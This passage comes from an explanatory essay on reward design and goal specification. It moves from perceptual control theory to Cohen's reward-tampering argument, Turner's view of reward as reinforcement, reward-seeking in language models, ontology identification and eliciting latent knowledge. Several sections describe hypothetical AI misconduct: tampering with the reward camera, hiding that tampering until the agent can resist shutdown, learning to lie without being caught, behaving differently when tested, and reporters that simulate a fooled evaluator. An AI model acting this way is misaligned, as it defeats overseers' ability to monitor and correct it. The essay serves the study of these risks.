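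None of this proves that fielders manage without an internal model. Zhao (2015), in *Locomotor Interception of a Moving Target*, points out that a fielder might use the changing image to update such a model and steer by it. If the model faded within moments and needed constant updating, the fielder would behave the same way as under direct control, and Zhao regards that version of the hypothesis as untestable.

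Altering gravity is another way to test whether fielders use a model. A fielder needs to know how strong gravity is to predict the landing point, but not to cancel acceleration. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) set gravity to normal, 10% weaker or 10% stronger. They analysed 11 people, who each ran after 900 virtual balls. The balls were launched from 40 metres away and landed 3 metres from where the person started. Gravity clearly changed the paths people ran. When it was stronger, they tended to move away from the ball, as they would if they expected it to stay up longer than it did.

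The best-fitting predictive model gave Earth's gravity a weight of about 0.19 and the simulated gravity the rest. When simulated gravity is 10% stronger than Earth's, this weighting makes a 3.5-second flight seem about 0.06 seconds longer than it is and puts the expected landing point about 0.7 metres too far back. The model accounted for about 98% of the variance in running speed, compared with 94% to 96% for a cancelling strategy. Even with extra adjustable parameters, the cancelling strategy predicted the wrong pattern of paths. The two make nearly the same predictions under normal gravity, so the 2009 experiment could not distinguish them.

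This is good evidence that people use some knowledge of gravity, but the task may have encouraged them to. The ball vanished after 90% of its flight, and people had to press a button when they thought it would arrive, without ever finding out whether they were right. Real fielders may both predict the ball's flight and respond to what they see. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a model that treats catching as an optimal control problem. In one such model, which Aguado and López-Moliner discuss, the agent relies on prediction if it has little time to watch the ball, and otherwise relies more on what it is seeing.

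People also seem to know things they couldn't learn from the cancelling strategy. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) had people run for fly balls and call "no" when a ball seemed impossible to catch. They found that the runners don't base this judgement on cancelling acceleration.

### Does the theory need an account of information?

Andrew Wilson, an ecological psychologist, accepts that behaviour is a closed loop. In *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory* (2016), he objects that the theory doesn't explain what information a task makes available, or how that information comes to depend on events in the world. Modellers can therefore use whichever variable makes the model fit. Ecological psychologists take their account of this information from Gibson.

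Marken replied in the comments that the theory lacks these things "because it doesn't need them". He argued that a theory should be judged by how well it fits the data. In his own model of catching, the fielder controls the ball's optical velocity. He said this model fit the data better than models in which the fielder cancels the ball's optical acceleration or keeps its image moving in a straight line, even when people chased toy helicopters that flew irregularly.

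Marken and Wilson argued longest over an experiment in which people turned two flags by hand. The flags could move in step while the hands did not, and Marken's model, which controls the angle between the flags, reproduces this. But people who try to keep the flags in opposite phase tend to slip into symmetrical movement as they speed up, and Marken admitted that his model does not reproduce that switch. Wilson argued that people judge the phase from the relative direction of the two movements, and pointed to a model by Geoff Bingham that uses relative direction and does produce the switch. Marken doubted that Bingham's model could handle the uncoordinated hands, and considered the two models even.

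Marken is right that an experimenter can use the disturbance test to discover what someone controls, without a theory of information. But the test would not explain why controlling that variable gets the ball caught. The explanation came from the geometry of a falling ball, which is a fact about the world and could have been different. Anyone who wants to know whether the behaviour will still succeed somewhere new needs that kind of fact. A person choosing a robot's reward needs to know this, so Wilson's argument is stronger for reward design.

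### What both sides depend on

In the same exchange, Wilson says that the values people aim for must be "tied to the task dynamics" or their behaviour won't work. Marken says this isn't true of the reference values, but he accepts that the loop's sensitivity and speed must suit the physics connecting its output to its input. Both assume a stable relationship between what the organism senses and what happens outside it. While that relationship holds, controlling the sensed quantity also controls the world. The lamp broke it for the heater, and the loudspeaker would break it for the beaver. In the Brown laboratory there was no real ball, so the players could hold the acceleration of its image at zero without catching anything.

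Prediction doesn't remove this dependence. In Aguado and López-Moliner's model, a fielder who estimates where the ball will land relies on the strength of gravity and the size of the ball as well as on geometry, and makes mistakes when gravity changes.

The law is not enough by itself, because the agent must also have no easy way to break it. A fielder can hardly change how the ball's image moves except by running, so the only practical way to cancel the acceleration is to go where the ball is going. Someone who could program the headset could stand still and display a ball that rose steadily. Neither Wilson nor Marken discusses this, and they had little reason to, since a ballplayer can't edit the view. But an agent that can rewrite its own inputs can easily break the law, and the blue-block robot can do so almost as easily with its pot of paint.

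One of the theory's defenders argued in the comments that organisms come to control useful quantities through the kind of selection Heider described, keeping whichever internal changes improve control. But this selection gives no assurance that the quantities they control will still be useful in a room with a new lamp, or with paint.

### Disturbing a robot

An experimenter could use the disturbance test on a machine too. To learn whether the blue-block robot protects its camera reading or the blocks, the experimenter has to disturb each without disturbing the other.

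Suppose the robot has gathered the blocks and 30% of its image is blue. The experimenter covers half the lens with a white card, which cuts the blue to 15% without moving the blocks. In another test, the experimenter scatters the blocks and puts a photograph of them gathered in the corner in front of the camera, but the robot can still use its gripper to detect that the corner is empty.

| Disturbance | A robot that protects the reading | A robot that protects the blocks |
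|---|---|---|
| Card over half the lens, blocks in place | Adds blue to the rest of the view | Has no reason to add blue |
| Blocks scattered behind a photograph, gripper finds the corner empty | Leaves them scattered | Gathers them again |

The paint has to be within reach, because a robot with no easy way to add blue may leave the view alone whatever it is protecting. The experimenter should ignore any attempt to pull the card off, since a robot that cares about the blocks also has a use for a clear view. The gripper has to be there so that the robot can tell that the blocks have moved. Otherwise, even a robot that cared about them would do nothing, and the experimenter would learn only that the robot had been fooled.

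For the same reason, the test can't distinguish a robot that protects the blocks from one that protects its own belief about them. Both act on the evidence they have, so an experimenter who fed false readings to the gripper as well as the camera would deceive both. A test that could tell them apart would have to give the robot a chance to corrupt its own evidence, knowing that it was doing so. A robot that wants only to be confident might take that chance, while one that wants the blocks in the corner would gain nothing by it.

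A failure to act is also hard to interpret. The robot may not be trying to control the variable, or it may never have learned what to do about a card on its lens. Repeating the test with disturbances it knows how to correct would help distinguish these explanations, but less so if the robot could recognise an experiment and had a reason to behave differently during one.

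## What a learner trained on a reward signal comes to pursue

Suppose a designer trains two copies of the blue-block robot with the same starting parameters and the same random numbers. The first copy's reward comes from its camera image, and the second's comes from a scale under the corner. The training room contains no paint, and the two rewards happen to be equal in every episode. The robots then make identical updates and finish with identical parameters, so they pursue the same things. What a reward function takes as input therefore can't by itself determine what the learner's goal is about.

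The training record doesn't determine the goal either. It fits at least three goals: getting the blocks into the corner, making the image blue, and making the reward device put out a high number by any means. These call for different actions only if the robot can paint something or reach the device, which it has never been able to do. The designer could rule out the image goal by adding episodes in which the image is misleading and entering the correct reward by hand. But the record would then fit the goal of getting the person at the keyboard to enter a high number as well as it fits the goal of moving the blocks into the corner.

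A learner may investigate where its reward comes from if it plans by reasoning about that question, but it may never consider the question if its behavior has only been shaped by training updates.

### A magic box and a sheet of paper

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced planner would investigate what determines its reward and end up pursuing the sensor reading. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, in The Conversation, outlines the argument for general readers. Cohen explains it step by step in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

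The thought experiment starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, so a badly chosen measure can't explain the outcome. A camera films the display, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The designers have defined success by the state of the world.

Two hypotheses explain every reward the agent has received so far: the reward equals the number on the box (the distal hypothesis), or it equals the number the camera sees (the proximal hypothesis). The agent can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis, and from then on the agent will plan to control what the camera sees.

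Cohen lists six assumptions, which amount to the following:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so it seeks information that is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with what the agent could gain from them.
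5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. The agent would probably beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest it could win.

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment, and the last two make it dangerous. According to The Conversation, the agent would never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera will see a 1 forever. It could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, and people need that energy too.

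A small calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step. Holding a card marked 1 in front of the camera earns 1 per step if the proximal hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false. The agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of $p$ and cares about its next $N$ rewards. Trying the card for one step, and keeping it there if it works, gains $0.4N$ if the hypothesis is true and loses 0.6 if it is false. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if

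$$0.4N\,p>0.6\,(1-p),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{3}{2N+3}.$$

An agent maximizing its next five rewards should try the card only if $p$ is above 23%, but for an agent maximizing its next thousand, a $p$ of 0.15% is enough.

The calculation leaves out the people who would switch the agent off if they saw the card. Cohen expects a long-term planner to avoid conspicuous tampering until it could defend itself. Ring and Orseau similarly imagined a goal-seeker securing itself before it used the delusion box. Cohen thinks that overwriting the memory cell that holds its reward would not be enough for the agent, for the same reason.

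### Where the assumptions can fail

Cohen accepts that the third assumption is false for a chess program. "Winning brings reward" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess and can be interfered with, so a rational program would spend no time on the second. But an agent that does useful work in the world already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

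During training, the designers could hold up the paper themselves and use a signal, such as a button, to tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen points out that the proximal hypothesis would still fit all the data if it became "the reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button." If the added condition makes the hypothesis ten bits longer, and the agent halves a hypothesis's weight for every bit, as AIXI does, it will have about a thousandth of the weight of a rival that started out equal. In the example above, that penalty stops an agent with 1,000 rewards ahead of it from experimenting, but not one with 10,000. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether designers could make the penalty large enough.

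An agent with a shorter horizon gives up a larger share of the reward it is maximising when it experiments, and it has less time to seize control. But an agent that maximises reward until an hour is up could still gain by breaking the clock. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption. It judges each plan by whichever plausible world model predicts the worst outcome, so it tends to avoid doing anything radically new, including experiments.

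All of this assumes that the agent is trying to maximise reward, whatever reward turns out to be. An evidentialist agent could treat the number on the paper as a misleading sign of value and carry on. A robot that only wanted the blocks in the corner would have no reason to care which hypothesis was true.

### Reward as reinforcement

Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent optimises. On his view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations need not be about reward. The policy-gradient method REINFORCE, one of the algorithms he had in mind, makes this easy to see. After the network takes action $a$ on observation $o$, the method changes the network's parameters $\theta$ by

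$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid o)$ is the probability the network gave to that action, $\alpha$ is a step size and $R$ is the reward that followed. The gradient supplies the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward only scales the step. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent or predict $R$.

If the robot gets a reward for closing its gripper on a blue block, the update strengthens whatever processing produced that movement. That processing may well detect blue blocks and steer the robot towards them. Early in training, it is unlikely to include anything about the reward device for the update to strengthen.

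Turner proposes a behavioural criterion that a reward optimiser reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He sees no good reason to expect that preference by default. Theorems showing that a learner converges to the highest-reward policy assume that it explores thoroughly. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance per episode of painting the wall, it has only about a 1% chance of painting it at least once in 10,000 episodes, and until it does, the reward for painting cannot contribute to an update. A robot that already wants the blocks gathered and understands its own training also has a reason to leave the reward device alone, because pressing it would train away that desire.

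Training does select for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the right instead. If the agent learned a goal, that goal was neither the reward signal nor the coin.

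If Turner is right, the choice between $R(o)$ and $R(s)$ determines which behaviour training will strengthen, not what goal the agent has. It matters only in episodes where the two give different rewards. If the robot happens to paint the wall in training, the camera rule will strengthen painting and the room rule won't. The designer can avoid a painting habit by computing the reward from the blocks, or by keeping the paint locked away until the robot has learned to pursue something else.

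Turner limited the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a world model for planning, though he expected similar lessons to hold more widely. He granted that AIXI maximises reward. In 2025 he also conceded that language models' earlier training on text makes thoughts about reward available from the start, so training on human ratings may well reinforce those thoughts.

### Can an agent do well without trying?

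On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen responded to Turner's view by asking whether an agent could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to. He imagines an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it has to work out in the first few rounds what each game rewards, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as information about what it should be doing. It can then interfere with that observation. Cohen thinks talk of "wanting reward" hides how much the two sides agree. He considers "it is certain its reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" to be two descriptions of the same program. The first, which is his, draws attention to the enormous bias needed to produce such a program.

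This reply is strong for agents that have to discover their task as they go, which includes most useful assistants, but it is weaker at explaining what they would do next. A driver relies on the fuel gauge but doesn't want to jam the needle at "full", because the driver knows the gauge is there to measure fuel. Whether a trained agent would understand a score in that way depends on what else it learned, which neither Cohen's argument nor Turner's establishes.

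They also disagree about evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people aim to do so. Turner argues from this that selecting for something need not produce an agent that pursues it. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and unfinished, and that it responds only to lives people have actually lived. Sperm banks are too recent for it to have shaped how people respond to them, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world could train its policy on imagined situations like this before they occurred. This answer limits where the analogy applies only for learners that train on imagined situations, and Turner chiefly had other methods in mind.

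### Agents that plan with learned values

An agent can find a rewarding action by prediction instead of exploration. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent that learns to predict the world, itself and its own rewards. If such an agent predicted its rewards accurately and always chose the plan with the highest predicted reward, it would paint the wall whenever painting would bring more reward, even if it had never painted before.

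Its predictions may not be accurate, though. Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, stresses that a planner of this kind judges a plan by its learned value function, while the true reward function responds only after the agent has carried out the plan. When people refuse an addictive drug, as Hibbard refuses meth, they act on their value function, which rejects the drug, even though their reward function would favour it. Some people even take medicine that stops alcohol or opioids from being rewarding, which amounts to editing the reward function to match their values. A robot's designer may not want the robot to do the same. If the agent's plan is to edit its reward function or copy itself onto another computer, a correction afterwards comes too late.

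A toy learner shows what such a value function might contain. It values a plan at $w_B B+w_I I$, where $B$ is 1 if the plan puts the blocks in the corner and $I$ is 1 if it makes the image blue. Both weights start at 0. While $B$ and $I$ always agree, the rewards determine only the sum of the weights, which must be 1. Ordinary gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at 0.5 each. If the network represents the blocks three times as strongly, with $B$ equal to 3 instead of 1, the blocks contribute 0.9 of the value and the image 0.1.

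| Training | Gather, camera on the blocks | Gather, camera on a white wall | Paint the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paint | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No paint, blocks represented more strongly | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Painting included, reward from the image | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Painting included, reward from the blocks | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the learner values a mixture of the room and the image, in proportions that depend on the network rather than the designer's rule. The rule determines what the learner values only in the last two rows, after training has included enough painting.

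In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes two dangers of training an agent with a reward function. If the agent is trained too little (under-sculpting), its desires depend on accidents such as how strongly its network represents blocks. If it is trained too much (over-sculpting), its desires fit the reward function so closely that it exploits the function's mistakes. Byrnes considers whether designers could stop updating the desires at some point. He thinks switching off all these updates after a fixed time would be too crude, and he has no neat solution.

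Commenters on the post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* discussed the same issue. One repeated the argument that an agent has no reason to wirehead if it judges plans with its current values. Another replied that this depends on what those values are. A value function built from the language model GPT-3 might give a high rating to a plan to type a command and then feel amazingly good. Likewise, the robot in the table's third row would paint the wall because its current values favor doing so. The narrower claim that survived the exchange was that the agent's values should refer to hidden variables in its world model, as they do in Hibbard's proposal.

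### How a football team becomes rewarding

In people, learning seems to change even what triggers the reward signal. The philosopher Chandra Sripada calls this process reward attachment in his 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. His example is the Detroit Lions, an American football team. A child is not born interested in the Lions, but does respond from the start to companionship with a father and friends and to displays of athletic skill. The child repeatedly encounters the team alongside these things and so becomes attached to it, and the team becomes a source of reward signals in the child's brain. The child then learns the value of particular actions from those signals. Sripada suggests that latent-variable learning, in which a learner infers a hidden cause behind several things it observes, is a decent first account of how attachment works.

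On this account, the reward signal is in the head, but it comes to be produced by something in the world that nobody had to specify in advance. The learner is born with a basis for forming attachments. A designer who copied this arrangement could leave "blue block" out of the reward function and let the robot become attached to the block through simpler cues, but the robot might become attached to the paint instead.

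Byrnes explains that a brain might need something like this because genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that a person merely knows to be nearby. If a spider were punishing only when seen, people would learn to close their eyes. He proposes that the brain's reward system generalises from seen spiders to unseen ones, so that believing a spider is near stays unpleasant with the eyes shut. Thought alone can then produce reward, as when someone realises that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment. The reward then depends on beliefs about the world, much as a belief reward does, although the brain did not start with a list of good and bad states.

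Unlike Turner, Sripada holds that the inborn basis fixes what an agent seeks for its own sake. He argues that an agent whose reward function favours cheese cannot knowingly and competently choose grapes instead. By "knowingly" he means with an accurate value function, so his claim is about an agent that has learned everything about its rewards. Turner's agents and the people who refuse the drug have not learned that much. Sripada would have to say that those people misjudge the drug's value, which is an odd thing to say of someone who understands exactly what it does.

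### Whether training favours reward-seeking

Language models make Turner's 2025 concession relevant to the dispute again, because they can represent the process that scores them, which Højmark and colleagues call the grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can therefore earn high reward without being a reward-seeker. It may also seek reward on programming tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation.

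They give several reasons to expect more reward-seeking. Working out what the grader rewards is a single strategy that works across many kinds of task, whereas a habit learned for one task may be useless in the next. More capable models also know more about their own situation, so they can discover the strategy sooner. And as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that shares the developers' aims, so training cannot penalise only the reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues report that sensitivity to the grader's preferences tended to rise during one training run of OpenAI's o3 model.

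Turner had anticipated part of this in 2022. He accepted that training on a wide range of tasks might strengthen reward-focused thinking across all of them, but each task's own habits only within that task. He added that the same training selects equally for doing the tasks. The selection is equal only while the grader is right. Suppose the grader wrongly rewards a bad answer over a good one in 2% of episodes. A model that always gives the rewarded answer scores 1, while a model that always does the intended task averages 0.98. The difference is small, but it always favours the first model, unless the drawbacks of guessing which answer will be rewarded outweigh the gain.

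Byrnes makes a similar argument about dishonesty. A penalty for lying could teach the learner either not to lie or not to get caught, and he expects it to learn the second, because the reward function will miss lies that are sneaky enough. He applies this to every reward that depends only on visible behaviour or the state of the world, so in his view moving from $R(o)$ to $R(s)$ doesn't solve the problem. A reward on the true state could in principle penalise even an undetected lie, but every working reward is computed from a measurement, which would miss that lie.

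Even a confirmed reward-seeker might not want reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, for example because a low score would lead its developers to modify it. Their definition covers both, since both act on their beliefs about the grader when there is one. The second kind has no reason to keep pleasing graders that can no longer affect anything it cares about.

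## Whether a goal about the world can be specified

A designer who doesn't trust training to produce the right goal could write the goal into the agent as a utility function on its model of the world, as Hibbard proposed. But the agent learns that model after the goal is written, and the model may be a vast program that nobody can read, with no part that corresponds to a block or a diamond. This is the main objection to world-based objectives, and it applies even if the agent would pursue any goal it was given.

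### An agent that makes diamonds

Yudkowsky (2015) asks in *Diamond maximizer* how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Diamond seems like an easy goal to specify because it can be defined precisely as carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. If designers can't specify even this goal, they probably can't specify happiness either.

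The article *ontology identification* first tries to give the goal to AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs that predict its observations. The designer knows what a program's output means, because it has to match what the webcam delivers, but nothing fixes the meaning of the program's internal states. One program might track every atom in the room in an unknown format. Another might simulate a whole universe in which a civilisation evolves and works out what the webcam will show. To count the diamonds according to that second program, a utility function would have to find the civilisation and read its thoughts about diamonds. No known rule can count the diamonds for every program.

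The designer could instead require every hypothesis to describe the world in one readable format. Suppose a designer who knows only the physics of 1900 allows only hypotheses about worlds made of indivisible atoms, and each hypothesis gives every atom a type number and a list of the atoms bound to it. Carbon is type 6, so the utility function can determine the amount of diamond under any hypothesis by counting the type-6 atoms bound to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

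When the agent's experiments reveal quantum physics, it can't adopt a quantum model, because none of its hypotheses has that form. Its simplest remaining explanation is a giant computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. Under this explanation, a real diamond is data inside the computer, so the agent would give it no value. The agent would try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined world outside the computer, and it is hard to predict what it would do in our world as a result.

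The example is deliberately unrealistic, but *ontology identification* predicts that a practical agent will meet the same problem once it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds, long before it discovers new physics. The new representation may also require a choice that the old one left open. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so a definition that doesn't mention neutrons doesn't settle whether it counts. The agent could ask its programmers, but if its definition of "programmer" also uses the old representation, it has to solve the same problem to find them.

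### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an agent whose goal is no longer well defined after it replaces its ontology, the set of states or things that its model contains. He notes that AIXI avoids this problem because its possible percepts stay the same whatever model it uses. He rejects this solution because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment.

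His method starts with an old model, whose states have utilities $U(s)$, and a new model, whose states have none. Both have finitely many hidden states and the same actions and observations. He looks for a map $\varphi$ that gives each new state $s'$ a probability of corresponding to each old state $s$. The utility of a new state is then the average

$$U'(s')=\sum_s \varphi(s\mid s')\,U(s).$$

To choose $\varphi$, de Blanc adds a second map, from old states to new ones. The agent can then predict an action's effect in the new model indirectly, by translating its state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. The best pair of maps makes these indirect predictions agree as closely as possible with the new model's direct predictions. The same must hold in the other direction, and for observations as well as states.

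In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found the map between the old cells and the new ones shown in the table. The last row applies the same map to a different goal, being in old cell 3.

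| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell it corresponds to | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal is the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal is old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

The agent whose goal is the right end still goes there, as it should. The agent whose goal is old cell 3 goes to new cell 4. That is correct if the designer chose cell 3 because it was next to the right end, but wrong if the designer chose it because it was two steps from the left end. The old utility function doesn't record the reason, because both descriptions fit the same cell in the old corridor.

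De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how anyone has labelled their states. This creates a problem for goals about well-hidden facts, such as the robot's goal of putting a parcel on the correct one of two shelves when no observation will ever show which is correct. If the two possibilities are otherwise alike, a map that swaps them fits exactly as well as the right map, so the translated goal may reward the wrong shelf. The ends of the corridor don't have this problem because they look different from each other.

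De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that a person could understand the old model well enough to assign the original utilities.

### A utility function for every possible world

If the utility function covered every model the agent could ever adopt, nothing would need translating later. Alex Mennen's post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* proposes this. Ordinary AIXI gives a sequence of actions $a$ and observations $o$ the weighted value

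$$\sum_{q\,:\,q(a)=o}(r_1+\dots+r_m)\,2^{-|q|}.$$

The sum runs over the programs $q$ that would output these observations in response to these actions, and $|q|$ is a program's length in bits. The rewards are part of the observations, so every program in the sum has the same total reward. Mennen's version replaces that total with a utility that can differ between programs:

$$\sum_{q\,:\,q(a)=o}U(q,a)\,2^{-|q|}.$$

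Since a program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens in that program's world, $U$ can depend on things the agent never sees. Suppose two programs fit everything the agent has observed. One is 100 bits long and describes a world with a diamond in the vault, and the other is 102 bits long and describes a world with a glass copy there. The first has four times the weight, so if a diamond is worth 1 and glass 0, the agent's expected utility is 0.8. The agent would not raise this figure by showing itself a picture of a diamond.

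Mennen contrasts this with an earlier proposal, by a writer called Anja, to define utility over actions and observations. Under that proposal, a designer might give high utility to histories in which the agent seems to rescue a princess, and the agent could produce them by playing Super Mario. A utility function on programs can distinguish a real princess from one in a video game. Averaging $U(q,a)$ over the programs that fit a history still gives a function of the history, so the advantage, as with Hibbard's formula, is in what the designer has to specify.

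But the designer now has to write a function that recognises a diamond, a princess or a delusion box inside any program, including the one with the civilisation. Mennen's formula includes a term for this function but does not define it.

Even if a designer had the function, AIXI's hypotheses need not include the true world, because they are all computable and a world that contains AIXI is not. AIXI could still predict its observations as well as any computable method does, but its utility function would be applied only to approximations of the world that had gained weight by predicting those observations. Accurate predictions would therefore not ensure that the agent valued the right thing. If the diamond is in a drawer that nobody will open, a program with an empty drawer, or with no drawer, can predict the webcam perfectly.

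### The camera and the diamond

Large neural networks raise the same difficulty in a more practical form, because designers can train a network to predict things without knowing how it represents them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a "SmartVault", a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A trained model takes in the camera feed and a possible plan for operating the machinery, and predicts what the camera will show. The system then carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people.

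Some videos look good because the plan tampers with the camera or swaps the diamond for a fake, and people who see only the video can't tell. But the predictor has to take the tampering into account to get the video right, so in some sense it contains the information those people lack.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would get every training question right. One, a direct translator, reports in human terms what the predictor represents about the diamond. Another, a human simulator, reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when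 the designers most need an accurate answer.

The three wrote the report at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. De Blanc's $\varphi$ was such a map between models with four and five states.

One proposed strategy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool another person who is watching, and then supply the correct answers for training. A reporter that copied the watcher's beliefs would answer wrongly whenever the watcher was fooled. But suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one that the watcher misses. A reporter that simulated an extremely thorough watcher, who checked all 100, would answer correctly throughout training. It would still fail if the system later used a trick that depends on physics no person understands.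 AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but Christiano and colleagues point out that the predictor may have learned things by gradient descent that even scientists with AI assistants wouldn't discover with a similar amount of computing.

Another strategy is to penalise the reporter for the computation it uses. A human simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning, while a direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. But translation may need more computation as the predictor's model grows. For example, if simulating a person takes a million operations and translation takes one operation for every thousand variables in the model, translating a model with 100 million variables takes only 100,000 operations. With 10 billion variables, translation takes 10 million operations, more than simulation, so the penalty would lead training to favour the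 simulator. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less convincing than the others, because harder training questions might also increase the computation needed to simulate a person.

Christiano and his colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so they have not shown that the rejected strategies would usually fail. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that some strategy works even in the worst case.

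### What feedback on answers can guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves some of this with causal influence diagrams. In its model, an evaluator rewards the agent for giving the answer the evaluator considers most likely. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent is an "evaluation simulator", the general version of the human simulator. An honest agent would lose reward each time the evaluator was wrong.

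Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Honest agents and evaluation simulators then do equally well in training, so a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another may produce either. For example, a program trained to judge whether code is correct could learn to predict correctness or to predict an engineer's verdict. These predictions would differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch.

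The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. It shows that such training doesn't guarantee honesty, but not how often the training would produce honest agents. It also doesn't rule out methods that favour honest agents by examining their internal workings. The theorem assumes that the agent and its evaluator share the same variables, so the problem it describes would remain even if someone had solved the problem of the diamond maximiser.

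*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the quality of the oversight during training and telling the model each time how good the oversight is. In use, the model would be asked to behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. But nobody can supply training examples from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate, and Friedl and colleagues' theorem is about how extrapolation can go wrong.

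### Reading the answer from inside the network

Researchers can also look for information in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text, instead of relying on its answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple probes recovered correct answers from activations even when the model's output was wrong.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, tested five language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For 50 questions with known answers, they recorded the activations about two thirds of the way through the network after each correct and each incorrect answer. They used the average difference between the correct and incorrect activations as a direction. For a new question, they chose the candidate answer whose activations lay furthest along that direction.

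On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, this method chose correctly 72% to 81% of the time. Choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability was correct only 29% to 40% of the time. The comparison favours the new method because it learned from 50 labelled examples and the other used none. The method was also much weaker at judging answers one at a time. A correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one about 69% of the time, against 58% for the model's own probabilities and 50% for guessing.

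A direction learned from science questions beat the model's probabilities by 6 to 20 percentage points on exam questions in related subjects, but it did not carry over to TruthfulQA. In two of the models, the directions for different kinds of question were nearly at right angles, so there was no single direction for truth. An October 2026 listing gives the same work the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests Armstrong and colleagues have revised their conclusion. The high accuracies are therefore weak evidence that models' hidden states contain more knowledge than their outputs show.

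*MechELK* (2026) reports finding hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output was wrong or evasive. The method locates parts of the network that seem to carry the knowledge, then intervenes on them to check that they are not merely correlated with it.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the experimenters trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it, so the experimenters knew what each model was hiding. Another language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess the secret. Information from the activations consistently helped the auditor, but writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model continue was a simpler method and worked best in every setting.

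The SmartVault is harder than any of these tests. In the tests, the experimenters knew the right answers, so they could fit a probe and check it. For a theft that no person could detect, they would have to trust a probe fitted to other cases. The failure to carry over from science questions to popular misconceptions is a reason not to trust such a probe.

### Pointing with concepts the network has learned

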